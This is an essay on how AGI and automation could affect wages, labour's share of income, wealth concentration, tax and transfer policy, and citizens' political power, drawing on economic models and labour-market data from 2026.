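A job's future depends on whether economic growth requires it. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the economy does more of that work or its value rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts and design as examples. Machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, alongside any people who still do it, because leaving an essential task to a fixed number of people would limit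 growth. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + Σ C(s)H(s))

Here Q is the world's computing power and A is the value of one unit of it. H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and C(s) is the computing power needed to do the most demanding work such a person can do. A person adds as much to output as the computing power they save, so their wage is A × C(s). People in supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this, because otherwise companies would automate their work too.

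Labour's share of income then equals people's share of all computing power, counting brains as computers. It falls towards zero as Q grows, but this could take a while. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on an estimate from 2023. The computers are therefore equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while there are eight billion people. For labour's share to fall to 10 percent, computing power would have to grow at least 720,000-fold. That would take 11 to 15 years even at 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the stock of AI chips, and growth that fast rarely lasts that long.

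Restrepo also argues that total wages must be higher than before AGI. If a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and kept producing as before, they would earn their old wages there. If they could earn more in the zone than outside it, moving them would benefit the economy as a whole, but a competitive market leaves no such gains. So their wages outside the zone must be at least as high as their old ones.

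This result is weaker than it sounds, because Restrepo's baseline is an economy with no computers at all, and his model leaves out land, buildings and other machinery. Real workers would need all of these in their zone and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on other finite resources, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of many of them. Even where the argument holds, it applies only to total wages, so some workers can lose heavily while others gain.

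The losses could come gradually or suddenly. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each task only when doing so becomes cheap enough, and workers have time to move to other work. If chips are plentiful but the software doesn't exist yet, a new program can take over the last task in an occupation almost overnight. Pay then drops at once because the work no longer requires people with that skill. Office workers are more exposed to such a drop than manual workers, because the robots that replace manual workers have to be built one at a time.

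### Korinek and Suh's wage collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can collapse even before machines can do every task. Their model ranks tasks by complexity, meaning the computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines can do more complex tasks each year. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

As long as there is enough capital to do all the automated tasks, people work only on the tasks that machines can't do. Their labor is scarce, so they earn good wages. But if automation advances faster than investment adds machines, there aren't enough machines for all the tasks that machines could do, and some people have to do those tasks in direct competition with capital. Since workers can move between tasks, everyone's wage then falls to what a competing unit of capital earns.

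With the workforce set at one, the wage before this point is

w = A(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and A is the level of technology. Once Φ reaches K/(1 + K), the wage equals A. Korinek and Suh start with a Φ of 0.608, a K of 4.6 and an A of 0.5. If capital stayed the same, wages would therefore reach the bottom when machines could do 82 percent of tasks. The table uses the formula to show how investment changes the outcome. The starting wage is 100.

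| Tasks machines can do | Capital unchanged | Capital doubled | Capital quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 236 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

In their baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before full automation. In an aggressive scenario with full automation after five years, wages collapse after about three. Economic growth then settles at 18 percent a year in both scenarios. This figure comes from the same savings formula as Binder's estimate, which takes the 50 percent return on capital, subtracts 10 percent for wear and 4 percent for impatience, and divides the result by two.

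Wages don't have to collapse. Korinek and Suh find that if some harder tasks always remain for people, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages eventually collapse if the rate stays above 18 percent. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate of automation at 1.7 percent a year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks, perhaps most office work, and then slows down. Wages collapse but start to recover after about nine years, once investment has caught up.

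### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how scarce the replacement for a worker would be. In Restrepo's model, output grows in proportion to computing power, so a unit of computing power keeps its value, and so does the worker it could replace. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper relative to other goods, so wages fall too. In Korinek and Suh's main model, replacements are plentiful from the start. One unit of capital can do one worker's share of any automated task, and there are 4.6 units for every worker, so if full automation arrived on the first day, existing capital could do more than four times as much work as all the people. Real offices and lorries can't turn into robots, so the model exaggerates how suddenly wages would fall. Korinek and Suh partly correct for this in an extension where each machine suits only one kind of task.

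The size of the fall is also doubtful. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh keep one parameter of their production function fixed as machines become better substitutes for people. Keeping a different one fixed would be just as reasonable and could give a completely different wage. He adds that Korinek agreed in conversation that the choice had no particular justification. The drop from 100 to 36 is therefore best read as an illustration.

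Trammell suggests thinking of robots as extra people. If the population grows and investors give each newcomer as much equipment as everyone else has, wages needn't change. The effect of robots on wages therefore depends on whether investors prefer to buy equipment or more robots. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income, each worker uses $200,000 worth of equipment, and a robot that replaces one worker wears out no faster than the equipment. In his model, wages stay the same if the robot costs $300,000. If it costs more, investors buy more equipment and wages rise. If it costs $30,000, Binder's figure for a mass-produced robot, investors build robots until there is only $20,000 of equipment per worker, human or robot, and wages fall by 60 percent.

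Wages could also fall because AI improves some kinds of capital more than others. If fully automated factories improve much faster than the tools people use, investors will move their money to the factories and leave workers with less equipment. Trammell shows that this can push wages towards zero even when people and machines are not perfect substitutes. If both kinds of capital improve equally fast, wages rise.

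Limited supplies of land, minerals and energy can also hold wages down. Korinek and Suh modeled this by assigning 10 percent of income to a fixed resource in their most ordinary scenario, where machines take over only 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages in that scenario rise forever without the fixed resource, but with it they peak after about ten years, and labor stops being scarce after 25.

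Better technology could offset all of this. In Korinek and Suh's scenario where AI automates research, wages rise explosively even after workers are no longer scarce, because each worker produces so much more. Without runaway improvement, this effect would be weaker. If wages had fallen to 36 percent of their old level, recovery would take 52 years with technology improving by 2 percent a year, or 11 years at 10 percent.

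### A wage ceiling from the price of a server

The price of a server can be used to make a rough estimate of the ceiling on pay. Binder's eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, or $85,000 a year over five years. If electricity, upkeep and interest add $35,000 a year, the total is $120,000 a year, or $13.70 an hour with the server running continuously. The estimate also assumes that the server performs 3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly what Binder's estimates imply. The ceiling then depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a person.

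| Operations per second to replace a worker | People one server replaces at a time | Ceiling on pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 30 | $0.46 |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 | $4.60 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | $46 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.03 | $460 |

The first row corresponds to Binder's calculation, and the other three cover Restrepo's range for the brain. No American could live on the lowest of these wage ceilings, while the highest is above what nearly everyone earns now. Nobody knows which row is right, and AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain does for the same job.

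The wage ceiling would also fall over time. If the cost of computing halved every two years, as in Hanson's model, a ceiling of $46 an hour would fall below $10 in a little over four years, and one of $460 in about 11. The ceiling would be slightly higher for manual workers because replacing them also requires a robot body, but a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock for three years would add only about $1.14 an hour.

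These figures are the cost of running a server, but while chips are scarce, server owners can charge far more. If a server pays for itself in about a week, as Binder estimates, the first ones could earn many times their cost. Employers compare a worker's pay with the rent on a server, so wages could stay near their old level until companies had built enough servers to bring rents down. How fast chip factories expand may therefore matter as much to office workers as how fast AI improves.

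### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each party does the work that requires it to give up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour a server can translate 100 pages or answer 50 customer complaints, while a person can translate two pages or answer five. The server is faster at both, but in the time it takes to answer one complaint, it could translate two pages. The person could translate less than half a page in the time they take to answer one. It therefore makes sense for the person to answer complaints, which frees the server to translate ten more pages an hour.

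The person's work is therefore worth up to ten translated pages an hour. If translation sells for $2 a page, that is up to $20 an hour. If cheap computing lowers the price to 10 cents a page, it is up to $1. The person still has the same comparative advantage and can still find work, but the pay is now too low to live on.

That $1 would be enough if food and housing had become equally cheap. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that they might not, because food needs land and energy, and AI systems and their factories would compete for both. In the past, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and labour became scarce again. Wages could stay that low if machines can replace people and need fewer resources to keep going. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years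 and two in three within 100. He points out that people could still live well on income from other sources.

The pressure on wages from land alone would probably build slowly. If land receives 10 percent of income in the kind of production function Barnett uses, a hundredfold increase in both labour and capital reduces wages by only 37 percent. Trammell thinks models can safely ignore natural resources for now because their share of income is so small. A shortage of equipment could reduce wages more. If AI multiplied the labour supply a hundredfold before anyone built more roads, factories or machinery, and capital's share of income was 40 percent, wages would fall by 84 percent. Barnett thinks faster innovation could outweigh both effects for many years, which makes his one in three chance within 20 years look rather high for a world without a sudden leap in AI.

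### Jobs that customers want a person to do

Pay could rise above the ceiling in work that customers value because a person does it. In a variation of Hanson's model, such work keeps 5 percent of income, while all labour starts with 25 percent. Output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages eventually rise with it. If people can change jobs freely, the same equations imply that wages would halve in about two years, then grow by a third each year, passing their old level about four and a half years after the start.

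How much of this demand workers would need depends on economic growth. Pay and benefits now make up about half of US income. If robots made output ten times as large, customers would need to spend only 5 percent of their income on human work for workers as a group to earn as much as they do today. If output grew by 2 percent a year for 15 years, customers would need to spend about 37 percent. Jobs of this kind could therefore support a whole workforce after an industrial explosion, but probably not in a slow-growing economy where machines had taken over most other work.

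Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse a better AI doctor for their sick child. Most people would probably choose the AI, so jobs in which people mainly want a good result look less secure than common claims about empathy suggest. Sport and live music are safer, because the audience comes to see what a person can do.

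Society may also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Even these might not last if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, or if a robot priest became hard to tell from a person. These jobs are also too few to employ many people. A government could go further and slow down automation everywhere. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, this keeps wages growing indefinitely and reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy produces a small fraction of what it could have.

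Even where customers prefer human workers, pay could fall if the work is easy to learn. The blogger Gijs expects people to keep paying more for bread from a human baker, but notes that if many people who lost their jobs opened bakeries, competition would push prices down until baking was no longer profitable. He began making sourdough himself partly because a loaf cost about 15 Singapore dollars and the ingredients about three. A similar influx could hold down pay in cafés and childcare. The best-paid human work would probably be in jobs where customers want a particular person, such as a famous singer or a trusted adviser, but those jobs can't employ most of the workforce.

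### Jobs and pay in late 2026

In all these models everyone finds work at some wage, so falling demand for labour lowers pay without raising unemployment. In a real economy, some people would instead lose their jobs or stop looking for work, because of minimum wages or because they are unwilling to work for very little. A low unemployment rate is therefore only partial evidence that demand for labour is holding up.

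*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that US unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3 percent over the year while prices rose 3.7 percent, so an hour's work buys slightly less than it did a year earlier.

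The pattern of job losses does not suggest that AI caused them. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, more than any other sector Rainey lists, though AI and robots still do little of the work in restaurants and hotels. Factories added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI, and construction added 8,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Economists also disagree about how weak the labour market is. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics wrote that the economy can't create many jobs because most people who want to work already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a market with little hiring or firing.

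Layoffs because of AI still appear to be uncommon, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2026). It reports that firms mostly respond to AI by retraining their staff, though some have cut back on hiring and others have hired people to help them use it. A company's claim that AI caused its layoffs is weak evidence that it did, since investors may prefer hearing about automation to hearing about poor sales.

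Studies that try to isolate AI's effect give mixed results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) reviews several of them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that workers took up chatbots quickly, with only small effects on earnings and recorded hours in the first years. Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption reduced employment across US commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. In Europe, Albanesi and colleagues (2025) found that jobs more exposed to AI had grown before generative AI arrived, mainly in highly skilled occupations.

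Labour's share of income has fallen more clearly. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they come to less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which covers businesses outside farming, stood at 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Corporate profits rose 9 percent that quarter.

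Most of that decline happened before modern AI. The share peaked at 66.2 percent in 1960, and by 2010 it had fallen to about the 54 to 57 percent range where it has mostly stayed since (chart in Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). AI could therefore explain at most a few percentage points of the decline. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad among the older causes. Part of the decline also comes from tax law. The economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share to business owners who reclassified their pay as profit (reported by econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*).

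The recent fall in labour's share doesn't look like the result of automation either. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) found a pattern similar to that of earlier recessions, according to S&P Global (2026). Richard Audoly, one of the economists who wrote the paper, said that labour's share seemed to be falling in all industries. If AI were the main cause, the share should have fallen most in industries that use AI heavily, such as software and finance.

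Labour's share of income may not have fallen recently. The economist Joel Prakken adjusts the figures for the surge in customs duties, which fall almost entirely on private businesses, and finds no decline since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He allows that early effects in vulnerable industries may not show up in the national figures, and that spending on AI may take longer to change how income is divided.

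## Who would own the robots and what people would live on

If wages shrink to a small part of national income, households will have to live mainly on what they own or what others give them. The poorer half of American households hold only 2.3 percent of household wealth, while the richest 1 percent hold 32.5 percent, according to Federal Reserve data reported in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The top 1 percent's share is the highest since records began in 1989, up from 31.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (FRED's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*). The latest shares are partly forecasts, because the Federal Reserve bases them on a household survey that it runs only every three years (Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*).

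### From ownership to income

Before taxes and benefits, a group's income depends on its shares of wages and capital:

share of income = labour share × share of wages + (1 − labour share) × share of capital

The table assumes, in round numbers, that the poorer half earns a quarter of all wages and the richest 1 percent earns 8 percent. The middle columns use the Federal Reserve's wealth shares and assume that every dollar of wealth earns the same return. The last two columns use shares of the stock market instead, because the profits of automation would go mainly to companies. The poorer half owned 1.1 percent of stocks and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, and the richest 1 percent owned about 54 percent of stocks in 2023.

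| Labour share | Poorer half, by wealth | Richest 1%, by wealth | Poorer half, by stocks | Richest 1%, by stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15.9% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 26.4% |
| 45% | 12.5% | 21.5% | 11.9% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 9.1% | 25.2% | 8.3% | 40.2% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 30.1% | 3.5% | 49.4% |

When households are ranked by wealth, the average household in the top 1 percent starts with about 56 times the income of the average household in the poorer half. If labour's share of income falls to 10 percent, the ratio rises to about 330. The households in between still receive about two thirds of all income. But more than half of their wealth belongs to the 9 percent of households just below the top 1 percent, judging by figures in Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

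The economy would have to become 3.5 times as large for the poorer half to have as much income as before. That would take 63 years at 2 percent annual growth and less than five at 30 percent. Growth alone would not help people who own nothing and can't find work.

### Trammell and Patel's case for lasting concentration

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revisits the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because diminishing returns limited what the rich could earn from buying more machines, while the extra machines raised wages. They compare the rich to oasis owners who keep digging wells until water is so cheap that together they earn less than before. Robots that can do people's work would remove these limits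 on inequality.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.75 for American wealth and well over 0.9 for stocks. They suggest that after full automation, the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved the same share of income and earned the same return. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

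Differences in saving would widen the gap further, especially if returns were high. Suppose two families start with equal wealth, and one reinvests 90 percent of its capital income while the other reinvests half. After 30 years, the first family would have 1.8 times as much wealth as the second at a 5 percent return, and 8.2 times as much at a 20 percent return. An industrial explosion could therefore concentrate wealth within decades, while the same saving habits might take a century or more to do so in a slow-growing economy.

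Rich investors also tend to earn higher returns, partly because they can afford better advice and buy into private companies. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Founders sometimes become richer than families with old fortunes, but that would happen less often if AI systems started the companies and existing owners collected the profits. Inheritance would matter more, because a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back by working. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending too quickly.

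Recent data fit this picture only loosely. Since 2019, the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). But Bloomberg Government attributes the recent rise in inequality mainly to three good years for stocks, and a crash could reverse some of it.

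Who gets rich also depends on what stays scarce. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Trammell, starts from this idea. If chips were scarce, chipmakers as well as server owners would make large profits. AI developers could earn such profits only if rivals couldn't offer similar models. Robots made by many competing factories would probably earn ordinary returns. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to the people who shipped goods, not to railway owners.

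Owners of land and energy might eventually receive a large share of income, but natural resources now account for only about 5 percent of world income. Ordinary homes, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, would gain little value either way, because robot factories would not need suburban houses.

### Objections to permanent concentration

Standard growth models predict nearly the opposite. Korinek and colleagues explain that in these models companies can always build more machines in the long run, which returns profits to their usual level and leaves the productivity gains to workers. This happens only while production still needs people. The models therefore offer a good objection to forecasts for an economy where the need for human work still limits much of production, but only a weak objection to Trammell and Patel, who assume full automation. Their assumption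 allows for some human jobs, as long as customers don't shift most of their spending to human work.

A reply called *Dos Capital* lists conditions the essay leaves unstated. People must remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly even though machines outthink them, and governments must respect property claims indefinitely, however large. One commenter on the original essay expects AI systems, not the heirs of today's rich, to end up with the capital. That outcome is less likely if AI stays near human ability. The property condition matters in any scenario, because a war, a revolution or a new tax law could break up fortunes built over generations.

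Others doubt that inequality would leave anyone poor. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* suggests that even a tiny amount of redistribution, together with charity, might make the poor very rich by today's standards. In an economy 100 times the size of today's, 1 percent of output would be enough to pay everyone today's average income. The argument is much weaker if the economy grows at ordinary rates. It also doesn't address the concern, raised in *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, that people whose work nobody needs lose much of their influence, even if they live comfortably.

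### Transfers and wage support

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the statement "We Must Act Now", according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Stanford University's digital economy lab organised it, and some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed. The four-sentence statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, but does not compare policies.

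*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, evaluates eleven policies by how well each protects people's welfare, how much agency and democratic power it gives them, how feasible it is, and whether it would last across different scenarios. These aims can conflict. For example, a monthly payment protects welfare but gives the recipient no say in the companies that fund it.

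*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, assesses 24 measures and recommends a phased strategy based on a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income is below a threshold. If it guaranteed $20,000 a year and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no income would receive $20,000, someone earning $20,000 would receive $10,000, and payments would stop at an income of $40,000.

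The policy would cost relatively little while most people had well-paid jobs, and spending on it would rise automatically as wages fell. If most wages disappeared, it would become a basic income for everyone without much capital. It therefore suits a transition of uncertain speed, provided the government can tax something other than wages. An automated "multi-agent" evaluation produced the paper's ranking, so the ranking is closer to structured judgement than to evidence from trials.

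A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount. The table shows what it would cost after 15 years to pay everyone half of today's average output per person, if the population stays the same.

| Growth per year | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Cost as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 | 37% |
| 4.7% | 2 | 25% |
| 16.6% | 10 | 5% |
| 30% | 51 | 1% |

US governments now collect about 25 percent of output in taxes, so at 2 percent growth this payment would cost about one and a half times all current revenue. Even at 30 percent growth, it would take 23 percent of output after three years. A basic income may therefore be hardest to pay for in the early years, when many people have lost their wages but the economy is not yet much larger.

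A smaller payment could still reduce inequality considerably. At a labour share of 10 percent, a flat 25 percent tax on all income, with the revenue shared equally, would restore the poorer half's share of income to 15.9 percent, the table's figure for a labour share of 60 percent. But the tax would double the present tax take unless the payment replaced existing programmes.

Wage support is cheaper but depends on people finding other jobs. Wage insurance, for example, pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new pay. If a worker's annual pay fell from $70,000 to $45,000 and the insurance covered half the loss, it would pay $12,500 a year. Litan proposes a related policy and estimates its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

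In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five office and other cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, but pay in other jobs is 34 percent higher. Many displaced workers would mainly need income and training while they changed occupations. If robots then lowered pay in the other jobs too, this temporary support would become a permanent subsidy.

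### What governments could tax

Income from work is the main tax base in rich countries. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on it can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes reduce their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue from taxes on work is 46 percent of output at a labour share of 60 percent, 26 percent at 30 percent and 9.5 percent at 10 percent. Once the labour share fell below about 29 percent, these taxes could no longer raise as much as all taxes do today. The tax rate at that point would have to be almost 88 percent, so governments would have to switch to other taxes much earlier.

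Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving towards consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. A consumption tax applies to spending from any source, including old fortunes, and a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. If people consume two thirds of output, raising 25 percent of output would require a rate of 37.5 percent. If the government shared the revenue equally, people who consumed less than the average would receive more than they paid in tax.

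The consumption tax rate would have to rise if an industrial explosion diverted output from consumption into new factories. If consumption were half of output, the government would need a 50 percent tax to raise the same share of output, though a rapidly growing economy could fund today's services with a smaller share. High rates would also encourage evasion and lead people to do more for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. A flat consumption tax also wouldn't stop owners from accumulating capital, which is why Trammell and Patel prefer a progressive tax on capital.

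Capital taxes can slow growth by reducing investment. If a 4 percent annual tax on capital funded consumption and owners reinvested everything else, the doubling time would rise from 2.6 to 3 years at a 30 percent return, but from 12 to 35 years at 6 percent. The tax would therefore slow growth less when returns are high, but capital could also leave faster. If an investor had equal amounts in two countries and put all new investment in one because the other raised its tax, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade at a 5 percent return, or within a year at 100 percent. Robot factories would also not be tied to a country by the need for skilled local workers, so Trammell and Patel consider international coordination essential and expect it to become harder.

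Taxes on robots and computing power have the same drawbacks as other capital taxes. Korinek and Lockwood advise against relying on them unless autonomous AI systems begin to use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. In a simple version of that case, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best annual tax on AI-owned capital is about 4 percent, the rate at which people are commonly thought to discount the future. Taxes on robot cleaning or AI tokens make sense earlier if only final customers pay them, because taxing businesses too would discourage useful production. They also support taxing monopoly profits, possibly including those from scarce chips, but governments would struggle to separate these profits from the reward for a risky investment.

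Owners can't move land or mines abroad, and taxing unimproved land doesn't reduce the amount of it. A tax on natural resources can raise at most what those resources earn, which is now about 5 percent of income. That could not replace today's taxes in a slow-growing economy. But if output grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, resource income would equal half of today's output, about twice what US governments collect now. A resource tax could then pay for a good basic income while leaving most of the inequality in place.

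All these calculations assume that AI's benefits pass through taxable markets. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that GDP mostly misses the value of free services, and that these services would not bring in tax revenue either. It cites an estimate that Facebook earned about $8 billion in the United States in 2015 while its users received benefits worth $230 billion. A slow-growing economy with excellent free AI would therefore still have trouble paying for its welfare state.

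### Public funds and universal capital

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives them very little. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the state, can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays residents directly, while Norway's supports public services. Universal basic capital gives each person their own shares, with dividends and possibly votes.

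A fund large enough to support the country would cost about $43 trillion, more than a year of US output, if it bought a quarter of US household wealth. The richest 1 percent held about $54.5 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*, which implies total household wealth of about $172 trillion. If capital received 90 percent of income, the fund would earn about 22.5 percent of output.

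The fund could not spend all its earnings without falling behind other investors. If capital earns a return r and the economy grows at a rate g, a fund that wants to keep its share can spend only (r − g)/r of what it earns. That is two thirds at a 6 percent return and 2 percent growth, but only a quarter at a 40 percent return and 30 percent growth. Explosive growth would still make the fund's payments large, but politicians would be under pressure to spend money that would be worth far more if left invested for a few years.

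Giving people shares could reduce inequality before wages fell. If the government moved 10 percent of household wealth from the richer half to the poorer half, the poorer half would receive about 13.6 percent of income when labour earned 10 percent of all income, compared with 4.6 percent without the transfer. A permanent flat tax of about 20 percent, with the revenue shared equally, would have a similar effect. But people could sell their shares, invest them badly or borrow against them, so Trammell and Ho discuss limits on sales. The most extreme version they compare would also give citizens devices that could shut down or destroy the machines they owned.

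Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as insurance, because their value rises with AI's profits and, if AI disappoints, a government would regret buying them less than it would regret completely changing the tax system. But a government that bought at the top of a boom could lose a great deal even if AI eventually succeeded. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that American households had a record 33 percent of their wealth in stocks at the end of 2025.

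Companies could also promise to share unusually large profits, but such promises are voluntary. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the policies it recommends and announces $350 million in related investments, including $200 million for research on economic policy. The total is about a dollar per American, enough to pay for useful trials but not for anyone's living costs.

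### Countries that own few robots

Taxing robot owners in California would do little for garment workers in Bangladesh unless rich countries shared the money. Over the past 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once imported machines replace workers in poor countries instead of making them more productive. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income per person would reach almost a third after 30 years if its income per person grew by 6 percent a year and the rich country's by 2 percent, but would stay at a tenth if both grew at the same rate.

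Low wages would protect some exporters for a while. With the robot costs and the lowest computing estimate used earlier, a robot would cost about $1.60 an hour, so a factory could still profitably employ someone at $1 an hour. But a robot near the customer would save on shipping, and its cost would probably keep falling. Countries that depend on exporting clothes or routine office services could therefore lose sales before robots became cheap enough to replace workers in their own shops and farms.

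Poor countries could import robots too, but foreign investors would own many of them and take most of the profits. Trammell and Patel expect oil and other resources to help only some countries. Natural resources now account for about 5 percent of world income, and at that share the poorest countries would get only 5 percent even if they owned all of them. Foreigners already own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

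Poorer people would still benefit from cheap medicine, teaching and manufactured goods. A government could buy foreign shares now, while its exports still earn money, so that its citizens would own some of the machines that replaced them. But the countries that most need these shares have the least money to buy them, and buying them would leave less for schools and power lines, which may be the better investment if robots take decades to spread.

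## Political power and daily life in a robot economy

Every scheme for sharing the income from robots needs a government willing to share it. Governments now rely on their citizens to do the country's work, pay its taxes and serve in its army, which gives ordinary people some power even over rulers they can't vote out. That power could fade if machines did the work. People might then live comfortably on a basic income and have little say in how their country was run.

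### Why governments need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways people influence large institutions. People act deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also have influence because the institutions can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues think being needed may matter more than voting. This source of influence is easy to overlook because institutions in every society so far have needed people.

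States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education. Kulveit and colleagues credit that investment with helping both countries become democracies two generations later. Rulers also need people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law leniently. Police robots and automated surveillance would remove that discretion and might let a government stop a protest before it began.

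The essay series The Intelligence Curse compares AGI to oil. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a natural resource, so its rulers gain little by educating people whose work they don't need to tax. The rulers need only enough roads and workers to get the oil to a port. A government that lived on taxes from automated companies would have similar incentives, and they might be even stronger, because oil eventually runs out and people still have to manage it.

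The series suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on a few AI companies for revenue as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, that would be a sign that the resource curse was developing.

### What oil states show

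Some oil states provide for their people much better than others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The Intelligence Curse quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with oil money build welfare states when they fear a revolt.

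A ruler's source of income therefore doesn't determine how citizens live. But if fear of revolt protected the Omanis, their example is less reassuring, because a ruler with reliable police robots would have less reason to fear one.

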